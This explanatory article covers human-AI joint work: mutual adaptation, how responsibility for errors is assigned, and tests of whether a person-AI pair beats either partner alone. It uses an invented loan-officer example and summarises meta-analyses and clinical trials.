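# Mutual adaptation between people and AI, and responsibility for errors in joint work

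## What joint work, mutual adaptation and responsibility mean

Joint work between a person and an AI system is work whose result depends on contributions from both. A radiologist who reads scans alongside a program that marks suspicious areas does joint work, and so does a programmer who edits code that a language model drafted. Over months of such work, the person tends to learn when to trust the system, and the system's developers, or its own learning process, tend to tune its output to the person. This change on both sides, each in response to the other, is called mutual adaptation, bidirectional adaptation or co-adaptation. Anyone who sets up or judges such work has to ask whether the person's judgement can stay central and whether someone can still trace an error in the result to its source.

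### Joint work, tools and full automation

Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, has a broad term for such arrangements. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) uses the term "joint activity" whenever several agents, human or machine, contribute to one task. Read literally, that includes a person using a pocket calculator. Joint work differs from tool use in the kind of contribution the machine makes. A calculator carries out an operation its user has chosen, whereas a credit-scoring system produces an assessment of a loan applicant. The loan officer may reach a different assessment, and somebody then has to decide which one counts. Decision authority is the power to decide what is done in a case. Under full automation, the system's assessment becomes the decision without any human contribution.

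The line between joint work and automation is not sharp. If a bank officer signs every recommendation without reading it, the work is joint only formally, and the bank has in effect automated the decision. The finished product also doesn't show who contributed what. Ye (2026) points out in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that one person may write every sentence of a text whose central angle came from an AI system, while another may plan the whole text but let a system write most of the words.

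Some researchers treat every AI system as a tool, while others treat it as a teammate. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "teammate" because an AI system can have its own role, and because it and the other team members can depend on each other. The report prefers a comparison with teams of humans and animals, since it does not use the term to imply that the system resembles a person. It also holds that people can keep control over a teammate. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of these debates, describes another group of researchers who avoid both labels and speak of joint activity.

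That way of speaking goes back to the 1980s. Designers had often divided work by listing what machines do better and what people do better, then giving each task to the stronger side. In *Cognitive systems engineering*, first published in 1983, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) proposed describing person and machine in terms of cognition, whereas earlier studies had looked mainly at the physical and physiological side of the work. This approach led to the idea of a joint cognitive system, in which analysts study person and machine as one unit and ask how well it copes with its task. A bank using this approach would test officer and software together, because an accurate score won't improve her decision if it arrives after the officer has made up her mind.

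Treating a person and an AI as a single unit makes errors harder to trace, because each mistake is attributed to the pair. Traceability is the ability to establish afterwards which contribution introduced an error and who could have caught it. It requires evidence about each partner separately, which a measurement of the pair's overall performance does not provide.

### A loan officer and an AI system

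In an invented example, an AI system advises a loan officer at a bank. Each first assesses the same 1,000 applications alone, and the correct decision on each application, to grant or refuse the loan, later becomes known.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer right** | 840 | 60 |
| **Officer wrong** | 80 | 20 |

The officer alone errs in 80 + 20 = 100 applications, or 10%. The AI alone errs in 60 + 20 = 80, or 8%. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree in exactly the 140 applications where one is right and the other is wrong. Together they would make between 20 errors, if they settled every disagreement correctly, and 160, if they settled every one incorrectly.

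The pair achieves complementarity, which some papers call synergy, if it performs better than either partner alone. Here that means fewer than 80 errors. With 90 errors it would still achieve augmentation, which only requires performing better than the officer alone. The distinction matters in practice because pairs often do worse than their better member, as *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reports from earlier experiments.

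Two opposite failings reduce the possible gain. Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, as when the officer accepts the AI's answer in one of the 60 applications that she alone had right. Accepting it in one of the other 20 also counts, though there she has no better answer. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right, as when she insists on her own answer in one of the 80. Outcome feedback, or being told the correct answer after each case, can help her tell right output from wrong. Real banks can give only part of this feedback, because they see which loans go unpaid but never learn whether an applicant they turned away would have repaid.

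The figures in the loan example are made up, but real data can show a similar pattern. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human raters and AI models on 3,957 items that required judgements about things such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe plans. The most common answer among three unassisted raters was right on 12.7% of the items where Anthropic's model Sonnet was wrong, measured as a share of all items, and Sonnet was right and the raters' answer wrong on 15.5%. Both were wrong on about 22%, compared with 2% in the loan example, partly because the researchers looked for tasks on which people and models still made many mistakes.

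### Adaptation in two directions

The loan table describes the officer and the system before they have worked together. The Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment framework covers, among other things, what happens to such a pair over time. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) built it in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* from a review of 411 papers, selected from 34,213 published between January 2019 and January 2024. Alignment, in AI research, usually means making a system's aims match what people want. Shen and colleagues' framework has two directions. They objected that much alignment research treats the match as static and one-way, as if people's aims stayed fixed while engineers fitted the system to them.

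"Aligning AI to humans" covers how people specify what they want and how developers build it into a system. People may specify it openly, by writing principles or ranking outputs, or indirectly, through the options they discard. Developers can then train a model on this material and adjust it for a group or a single user. At the bank, the supplier might retrain the scoring system on the officer's past corrections so that it gives a steady employment history the same weight she does.

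"Aligning humans to AI" covers what people learn about a system and how they change their behaviour around it. Shen and colleagues include learning to criticise the system's output and to intervene, so the phrase does not mean that people must conform to the system. The officer adapts in this sense when she notices that the system misjudges self-employed applicants and starts reading their files more closely, and also when she starts skimming all the others.

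The framework extends beyond a single pair to institutions and whole societies. Mutual adaptation in joint work is narrower, because both changes must occur in the same partnership and each must respond to the other. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, describe something close to this, a reciprocal process in which people and AI co-adapt through interaction. Few studies examine mutual adaptation directly. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 23 used single-shot designs in which nobody adapted, 20 covered adaptation in one direction, and seven covered it in both. Only 11 observed more than one episode. These proportions are a rough guide, because the review aimed to catalogue mechanisms, not count every study. They are consistent with *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the framework paper, which lists long-term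 interaction and mutual understanding among the significant gaps in the literature.

The framework offers little guidance on errors. Shen and colleagues want people to become better at noticing an AI system's mistakes. They suggest interfaces that let users request a step-by-step justification, tools that check whether an output is true, and overrides that let an operator halt the system. These suggestions all concern mistakes that the AI makes and a person catches or misses. Shen and colleagues include accountability in their long list of human values, but they offer no method for deciding which partner introduced an error into a joint decision after the two have shaped each other for a year, or who must answer for it.

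### Cause, accountability, blame and liability

"Who is responsible?" is hard to answer partly because the word "responsible" has several senses. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a sea captain who got drunk every night and lost his ship with everyone else aboard. The captain was responsible for his passengers, because their safety was his job. He claimed that winter storms were responsible for the loss, meaning that they had caused it. A civil court found him responsible, meaning that he was liable.

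Responsibility for an error in joint work can mean four different things. Causal responsibility is how much a party's contribution changed the result, whether or not the party was at fault. Accountability is the duty to explain a result and answer for it. Blame is the moral fault that people assign to a party after an error. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or repair it.

In another invented incident at the bank, causal responsibility, accountability, blame and liability fall on four different parties. The AI system mistakes the monthly salary on a payslip for an annual one and recommends refusing a sound applicant. The officer sees only the wrong figure on her screen, agrees, and signs the letter. Causal responsibility lies chiefly with the AI system, because the decision would have been correct without its mistake. The head of lending took up the post after the bank had installed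 the system and played no part in the case, but is accountable because the job includes explaining and correcting the refusal. The applicant blames the officer, because her name is on the letter. The bank is liable and has to compensate the applicant.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which adapts Hart's senses of responsibility to AI, counts a party as a cause if its contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. By that test the officer's signature is a cause too, because it was part of what sent the refusal out. The test doesn't rank causes, so using the word "chiefly" to say that the misreading mattered more than the signature requires a measure of degree.

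Porter and colleagues explain that a person can help to cause an outcome without being at fault. They hold that she is morally responsible only if she helped to cause the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The applicant's blame is understandable but probably unfair, because the officer had not seen the payslip and so does not meet the last condition. The AI system is only a cause, since no legal system treats it as a legal person and, according to Porter and colleagues, it is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose to act differently.

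*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible for harm it did nothing to cause. The standard example is an employer who is liable for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues nevertheless list causal responsibility among the necessary conditions of liability. The two positions are compatible if liability requires that someone's wrongful act caused the harm, but the law decides separately who pays for it.

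Accountability is the notion people most easily confuse with blame. For Ye, it also covers who must explain an error, revise the decision and deal with the consequences. Records show where a judgement came from, so a complete log of the payslip incident would identify the misreading. It would not settle who had these duties, because that depends on the obligations of the workplace. Ye calls a judgement "unowned" when no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. If the bank had given nobody the head of lending's duty, the refusal would have been unowned. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) and other works call such a case an accountability or responsibility gap.

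### The moving baseline

Saying that someone introduced an error, or should have caught it, means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. That comparison needs a baseline, such as the officer's usual standard of care or the system's usual output, and mutual adaptation changes the baseline.

In her first week, the officer would have overruled the AI's wrong recommendation on any of the 60 applications that she alone gets right. After a year of mostly good advice, she reads such files quickly and accepts a wrong recommendation on one of them. Compared with her first week, she missed an error that she was able to catch. But she acted as she now normally does, and by that standard the explanation is whatever changed her, perhaps the system's good record or a manager who raised the number of files per day.

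The AI can also adapt to her. If the supplier retrains the system on her decisions, including some of the 80 in which she was wrong and the system was right, it may start to reproduce her mistakes. In the record of a later case, the error would first appear in the AI's recommendation, although the pattern began with her.

Even the standard of correctness can shift. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) uses the term "criteria drift", from work by Shankar and colleagues, for changes in users' standards as they work with a model's outputs. Lending is fairly well protected from this, because whether a borrower repays does not depend on the loan officer's opinion. Essay marking is much more exposed, because the examiner's judgement is the standard, and a year of reading AI-suggested marks may alter it.

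*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) proposes judging human-AI work over its whole course, as the behaviour of both partners changes together. The bank could sensibly test the officer and the system separately at the start and again at intervals, so that an error in the twelfth month could be compared with both a recent baseline and the original one. Someone would still have to choose which baseline to judge the error by. An employer may hold the officer to the standard of her first week, reasoning that maintaining it was part of her job. An engineer who wants to prevent the next error would find the recent results more useful, along with whatever they show about how her standard slipped.

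## Testing whether the pair beats the better partner alone

To find out whether the loan officer and the AI system do better together, the bank needs to measure the officer alone, the AI alone, and the pair on the same applications. Comparing the pair only with the officer can establish augmentation, but it will not show whether the AI would have done better without her.

### Three measurements on the same cases

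The officer cannot judge an application afresh once she has seen the AI's answer, so the bank can either assign officers at random to work alone or with the AI, or have each officer record her own answer before the AI's appears. The two methods can give different results. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians. After giving a first answer, 53 clinicians chosen at random saw a suggestion from OpenAI's model GPT-5 and could revise their answer. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of answers after the suggestion, but only 25.4% before it. The figure for the clinicians who worked without AI was 37.2%. The measured gain from the AI was therefore 20 percentage points over the clinicians without AI and 32 over the first answers.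 People may try less hard on a first answer when they know that help is coming, so a separate control group is the safer baseline.

The AI's solo score should also come from runs in which it has no access to the person's answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each medical case before considering the clinician's answer, but gave it both in the same input. The transcripts contained signs that it had not kept its analysis separate from the clinician's answer.

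With the three results in hand, the bank can apply a formal definition. A loss is a number that measures how far a set of answers falls short of the truth. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity on a set of cases as

L(pair) < min{L(person), L(AI)}.

If every wrong decision counts the same, the loss is the error rate, and the pair's must be below the AI's 0.08. For other tasks, the loss might be the average difference between estimated and actual house prices, or the money each mistake costs. The definition covers two partners. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that many real workflows have more, and that the order in which they contribute can then affect the result.

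By this definition a pair that makes 79 errors passes and one that makes 80 fails, although chance alone could easily produce that difference. Suppose the pair makes 70 errors, 10 fewer than the AI alone, because the officer overruled the AI rightly in 35 applications and wrongly in 25. If each overruling had been as likely to be wrong as right, she would still have got at least 35 of the 60 right about one time in eight. Even 1,000 applications may be too few, because only those in which she overrules the AI show whether she improves on it.

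### How far shared errors limit the pair

Even a perfect choice between the two answers would leave the 20 errors, or 2%, that the officer and the AI share. This limit depends on how far the partners' errors overlap. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure the overlap by the error correlation ρ, which is 0 when one partner's mistakes carry no information about the other's and 1 when the two always err together. If the partners' error rates are e₁ and e₂, the share of cases in which both err is

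e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂)).

If the officer's and the AI's errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of applications. They are both wrong on 2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. The next table keeps the officer's 100 errors and the AI's 80, and varies only the number they share.

| Errors in common | Error correlation | Disagreements | Fewest errors possible by choosing | Disagreements to settle correctly to beat the AI |
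|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 180 | 0 | at least 101 (56%) |
| 8 | 0 | 164 | 8 | at least 93 (57%) |
| **20** | **0.15** | **140** | **20** | **at least 81 (58%)** |
| 50 | 0.52 | 80 | 50 | at least 51 (64%) |
| 80 | 0.88 | 20 | 80 | impossible |

In the last row, the officer makes every mistake the AI makes. She may be a competent judge of loans, but she can't improve on this system's decisions, because the AI is right whenever they disagree.

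The table also shows that augmentation can mean little. If the officer settled all 140 disagreements by tossing a coin, she would get about 70 of them wrong. Adding the 20 shared errors gives about 90, fewer than the 100 she makes alone. Choosing at random always gives, on average, the mean of the two partners' error rates, so a person paired with a stronger AI improves on her own record even if she can't tell when the AI is right.

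Something close to the last row of the table occurs in practice. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports how intermediate physicians, senior physicians and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed 40 cases. It counts a group as right on a case if more than half the group's answers were right. Before the physicians saw the model's output, the model was right on 36 cases, the senior group on 23 and the intermediate group on 16. Neither group was right on any case that the model got wrong, so no method of choosing between a group's answer and the model's could have beaten the model. With the model's help, the senior group was right on 33 cases, including one that the model still had wrong. Working with a model can therefore occasionally produce a right answer that neither side had at first.

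### When confidence can settle a disagreement

When the two partners disagree, following the more confident one can fail even if both are calibrated. A partner is calibrated if 90% of the applicants it gives a 90% chance of repaying do repay, and the same holds for its other estimates. Both the officer and the AI are calibrated in the following invented set of 35 applications.

| Applications | AI's estimate of repayment | Officer's estimate | Outcome |
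|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | all repaid |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | none repaid |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | none repaid |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | all repaid |

If each partner grants a loan whenever its estimate is above 50%, each makes five errors alone. A pair that follows the more confident partner makes eight, because the more confident one is wrong in all six disagreements. Calibration measures how reliable a partner is over all its cases, so a well-calibrated partner can still be unreliable in the cases where the other disagrees.

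Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that the problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision, including averaging and majority votes, will sometimes do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it in effect always follows the same partner. The one exception is when a partner is completely certain, since a calibrated partner who is certain is always right. This leaves room for letting one partner decide while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

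The theorem assumes that nobody knows how the partners' errors are related. A bank can find out by recording both estimates and the outcome for each application. In the set of 35, the bank would see from this record that the applicants on whom the partners disagree do not repay. Refusing all six of them would leave two errors. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either this kind of joint data or errors known to be independent.

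Guo and colleagues show that some rule for combining two partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner if, and only if, the correlation between the partners' errors is below a critical value, ρ*. When errors overlap heavily, the remaining disagreements tend to occur when both partners are unsure, so their confidence gives little guidance. For two equally accurate partners who do only slightly better than chance, ρ* is roughly equal to their accuracy. Two partners who are each right 55% of the time could gain only if their error correlation was below about 0.55.

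These results rest on several assumptions:

- The rule uses only the two answers and the two confidence levels. It excludes discussion in which the partners arrive at a new answer.
- Confidence follows signal detection theory, a standard model of judgement under noise. Each partner receives a signal drawn from one of two bell curves of equal width, one for each correct answer. The further apart the curves are, the better the partner's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Guo and colleagues call this distance metacognitive sensitivity, d.
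- Sensitivity stays constant, so neither partner learns, tires or receives an update.

Guo and colleagues also show that the largest gain in accuracy that a rule can guarantee lies between Δd / (2√π · √(1 + Δd²)) and √(2/π) · √(Δd · e), where Δd is the difference between the partners' sensitivities and e is the better partner's error rate. A larger difference in sensitivity allows a larger gain, because a partner whose confidence is informative can signal when the other should take over.

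None of this helps the bank much. For the officer and the AI, the approximate formula gives a critical correlation of about 8, which rules nothing out because no correlation can exceed 1. With Δd = 1, the lower bound on the pair's gain is 20 percentage points, but the better partner's error rate is only 8%, so the bound cannot hold for partners this accurate. Guo and colleagues do limit the formula for ρ* to partners near chance. The counts in the overlap table give the bank a usable limit without such a model.

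Some data support the general idea. Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model. In the 2,153 pairings below the critical correlation, combining the answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points over the better partner. In the other 1,847, the gain was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, a formula combined the answers in this study, whereas the bank officer combines them herself, and experiments with real people have had worse results.

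### What experiments up to 2023 found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three measurements. These yielded 370 effect sizes. To compare results across tasks such as image classification and price prediction, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, corrected for small samples.

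On average, the pairs did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not achieve complementarity. They did achieve augmentation, meaning they did better than the person alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74).

Results varied widely between experiments, and the factor that mattered most was which partner was stronger. On average, the pair did better than either partner alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46, 0.28 to 0.66), but well below the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54, −0.71 to −0.37). One group of researchers found both patterns in two tasks that used the same type of interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the AI's help removed almost half their errors. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55%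 of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That was better than the 64% they would have got by choosing at random between their own answer and the AI's, but worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. This ability would matter a lot, since the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed. The explanation is plausible, but the review cannot confirm it because it compared different experiments. If it is right, the loan officer is at a disadvantage, since she makes more errors than the AI.

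Results also differed by kind of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27, −0.44 to −0.10). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, pairs did better on average (g = 0.19), but this average came from only 34 effect sizes and its interval, −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero. Creative tasks often combine an idea with a lot of routine work, which gives each partner something to do. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, so when they disagreed, one answer had to be discarded.

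### Whether people had a chance to learn

Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little opportunity to use the explanations. They recorded the design of each experiment in the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Typically, a participant came for one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without learning the correct answers. Only ten papers included outcome feedback. Without that feedback, people can read the AI's explanations but cannot find out whether the persuasive ones accompany correct answers.

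In August 2026 they reported the following estimates of the pair's performance against the better partner.

| | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments, no feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 272 |
| All experiments, feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 98 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Explanations, feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

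The contrast between the last two rows is large, at 0.60, although its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The positive value of 0.30 is uncertain, since it rests on only 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the evidence is correlational. The experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, though the direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each feature Vaccaro and colleagues recorded.

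Their reply weakens the claim that people and AI systems cannot combine well, but it does not establish that feedback would produce complementarity. In three datasets that recorded every case, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Someone who learns only to follow the AI will approach its accuracy, but to exceed it she must also learn where the AI fails. The bank would find this difficult to teach because its outcome feedback is incomplete and a default may take years to appear.

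### Results with generative AI

Most of the experiments in the 2024 review used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, covers experiments with generative AI and used AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 the agents had processed 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) and worse than the better partner (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. Hardly any of these studies were in the earlier review, so the agreement between the two reviews is good evidence that the pattern is real.

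Of the 451 experiments that compared human-AI pairs with people working alone, only 54 also measured the AI alone. Firms may be no more thorough in their own testing. In an interview for MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Michelle Vaccaro said that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommended randomised experiments that test people alone, AI alone and the two together.

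Many of the recent trials come from medicine, but their results are hard to pool. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria. Two of these gave comparable figures for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, but the 95% interval, 0.08 to 32.74, was too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt. Two studies that scored diagnosis and treatment together showed a gain of 4.88 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12), but the prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, was −31.65 to 41.42. In the studies that also tested the model alone, the pair did not always beat it.

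Individual trials are more informative. The next table compares three of them with the bird and hotel-review tasks. Its last column gives the two partners' average performance, which is the expected result of picking one partner's answer at random in each case.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 77% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 64% |
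| Kidney diagnosis, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| General diagnosis, GPT-4 | 75% | 87% | 82–85% | 81% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine (points) | 28.97 | 33.80 | 33.62 | 31.39 |

The clinicians in Bentegeac and colleagues' kidney trial were not choosing at random, although their result matches random choice almost exactly. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The clinicians relied too little on GPT-5, correcting 85 of the 178 answers where they were wrong at first and it was right. In Everett and colleagues' trial of general diagnosis, the pairs' scores did not differ statistically significantly from the AI's alone, and the AI's score came from only 30 responses. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* also found no significant difference between the pair and the AI, on five cases.

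The AI was the stronger partner in all three trials, so they fit the 2024 pattern. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* fits it less well. Experts outperformed a specialised model on 200 cases, but the model's help did not substantially improve their diagnoses. It did make them better at recognising and explaining uncertainty.

In the clearest recent case of complementarity, people answered questions while talking to an AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o 71%, and a small model called Llama-3.1-8B 39%. People who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either people or GPT-4o alone. Those who talked to Llama also did better than they did alone, although Llama was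 the much weaker partner. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received written advice and explanations from an AI but could not reply. They achieved only 21–38% of the gain that perfect choice would have given. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. Conversation may explain the contrast, because it can produce an answer that neither partner began with, and Guo and colleagues' limits do not apply to it. But the datasets also differ in tasks and models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conversation.

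Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with an AI was only partly predictable from skill at working alone (the highest correlation they estimated was 0.64). The bank's best solo officer might therefore not be the best one to pair with the system, and the bank would have to test her with it to find out. Riedl and Weidmann also think that people adapted to the model in these conversations but the model did not adapt to them.

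### Accuracy as the measure of a person's value

A bank might keep the officer for reasons that an error rate does not reflect. The simplest is that some errors are worse than others. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about radiology and bail decisions, where a person who prevents a few disastrous mistakes may be worth having even if the AI is more accurate on average.

Suppose, in the loan example, that a wrongly granted loan costs the bank ten times as much as a wrongly refused one, and that the 20 shared errors include ten of each. The pair grants a loan only if both partners would.

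| | Wrongly granted | Wrongly refused | All errors | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 40 | 60 | 100 | 460 |
| AI alone | 30 | 50 | 80 | 350 |
| Cautious pair | 10 | 100 | 110 | 200 |

The pair makes more errors than either partner alone but still costs the bank the least. It therefore fails the test on accuracy but achieves complementarity on cost. The formal definition allows either measure, so the bank has to choose one before it runs the test. For a fair comparison, the bank also has to consider how the AI would perform alone at a stricter setting. The supplier could set the system to require stronger evidence before recommending a loan, which might reduce the number of wrongly granted loans without involving an officer. Applicants' costs also differ from the bank's, since the cautious pair turns away twice as many sound applicants as the AI would.

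Ferrario and colleagues have further objections to treating complementarity as the standard. It is relative, so two poor partners can pass by doing slightly better together than either does alone. No pair can outperform a perfect AI, so a pair that includes one will fail the test however well the arrangement works. An overall gain can hide a loss for one group, such as self-employed applicants. The gain may also not be worth the time the officer spends checking each file. Ferrario and colleagues would therefore count past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a pair is reliable, alongside others such as stable performance after updates and clear accountability.

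These objections show that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good arrangement, but they don't show that the officer is valuable regardless of the result. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the bank cannot use the AI alone, and augmentation becomes the relevant comparison. Otherwise each claimed benefit must be measured separately, which few researchers have done. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that most used short-term measures of task performance. Authors often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them. A bank that keeps the officer to catch unusual cases could slip some into her files and count how many she catches. If it keeps her so that someone can explain refusals, it could ask her to explain a sample and check her reasons against the files.

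## Dividing decisions between person and AI

If the bank keeps both the officer and the AI system, it has to settle which of them decides each application and who answers for the decision. There are four basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who has decision authority | Who is usually accountable | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, officer decides | Officer | Officer | Accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice |
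| AI decides but passes uncertain cases to the officer | AI for the cases it keeps, officer for the rest | The manager who set the threshold, and the officer for the cases she receives | Confident mistakes that nobody reviews |
| Officer chooses which cases to delegate | Officer, until she hands a case over | Officer | Delegating too much, or delegating the cases the AI is bad at |
| AI decides, officer explains | AI | Officer towards the applicant, the bank for using the system | Mistakes that the officer notices but cannot correct |

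Most experiments on complementarity have tested the first arrangement. The second saves more of the officer's time, but the number of errors depends on which cases reach her. Suppose the AI passes on the 200 applications it is least sure of, and 50 of its 80 errors are among them. It then makes 30 errors on the 800 it keeps. If the officer makes 30 errors on her 200, the total is 60, which is better than the AI alone. If she makes 50, the total is 80, the same as the AI alone. Her overall error rate of 10% is a poor guide to how she will do on these 200, because applications that are hard for the AI may be hard for her too. Nobody reviews the applications the AI keeps, so its 30 errors there go uncorrected. The officer would have decided at least 10 of those 30 correctly, because she and the AI share only 20 errors.

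The person's skill may also fade. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Bainbridge's "irony of automation", in which people are left with the hardest exceptions and get less practice at dealing with them.

A bank can choose different arrangements for different kinds of case, and MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* describes a matrix for choosing by ambiguity and risk. The bank can also divide the work within one application. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that a language model lead where the test for an acceptable result is already fixed, and that a person lead where someone must choose between defensible assumptions. By that rule, the AI would extract an applicant's income and compute the ratio of debt to income, while the officer would judge whether a promised pay rise is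 credible. Nobody has yet tested whether this division improves judgement. The proposal does separate two easily confused reasons for involving a person, accountability and accuracy. Requiring a human signature settles who is accountable, but it doesn't show that the person makes the decision more accurate.

### Answering for decisions the AI made

The way a bank's staff share decisions with AI may differ from the bank's policy. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five had jobs in which a system scheduled work or guided management decisions. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system.

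The systems had three roles. For the doctors, the AI was an assistant that flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses. The doctors made the final decision and were responsible for it. They wanted help checking the AI's output, such as a warning that a scan's slices were too thick for the system to find a bleed reliably. Experienced doctors wanted short signals, while trainees needed fuller explanations they could learn from.

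In the banks, the AI was an arbiter. Automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and staff told customers the result. One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer had seen the system approve one applicant and refuse another in a very similar situation, and could only say he was sorry. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. Their experience suggested that the system had not accounted for these circumstances, but they had little opportunity to add context or change the result.

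In the third role, the AI was a manager. Some of these systems assigned shifts or stations, while others only made recommendations. Lee and colleagues counted the second kind as managers too if the workplace expected people to follow the recommendations and justify any departure. A recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed with the AI had to defend the choice to the team. The same could happen under the bank's advisory arrangement. If the officer has to write a memo when she overrules the AI but not when she agrees, the AI has more decision authority than the bank's policy suggests.

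Lee and colleagues call the bankers' position an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which a worker answers for an outcome that an AI system partly or fully decided. They recommend giving such workers explanations they can pass on to customers, including what change would have led to a different decision, and a way to correct a case when the system has missed something. With explanations alone, a banker could better explain a refusal she believes is wrong, but she couldn't correct it.

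The study shows that some workers are in this position, but 16 interviews cannot show how common it is. Almost all the workers in each role also came from a single field, so the bankers' difficulties may have come from banking as much as from the division of authority. Lee and colleagues did not interview customers, the designers of the systems or the managers who chose them. The interviews also do not establish that the disputed loan decisions were wrong.

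### When delegating suits the worker but harms the employer

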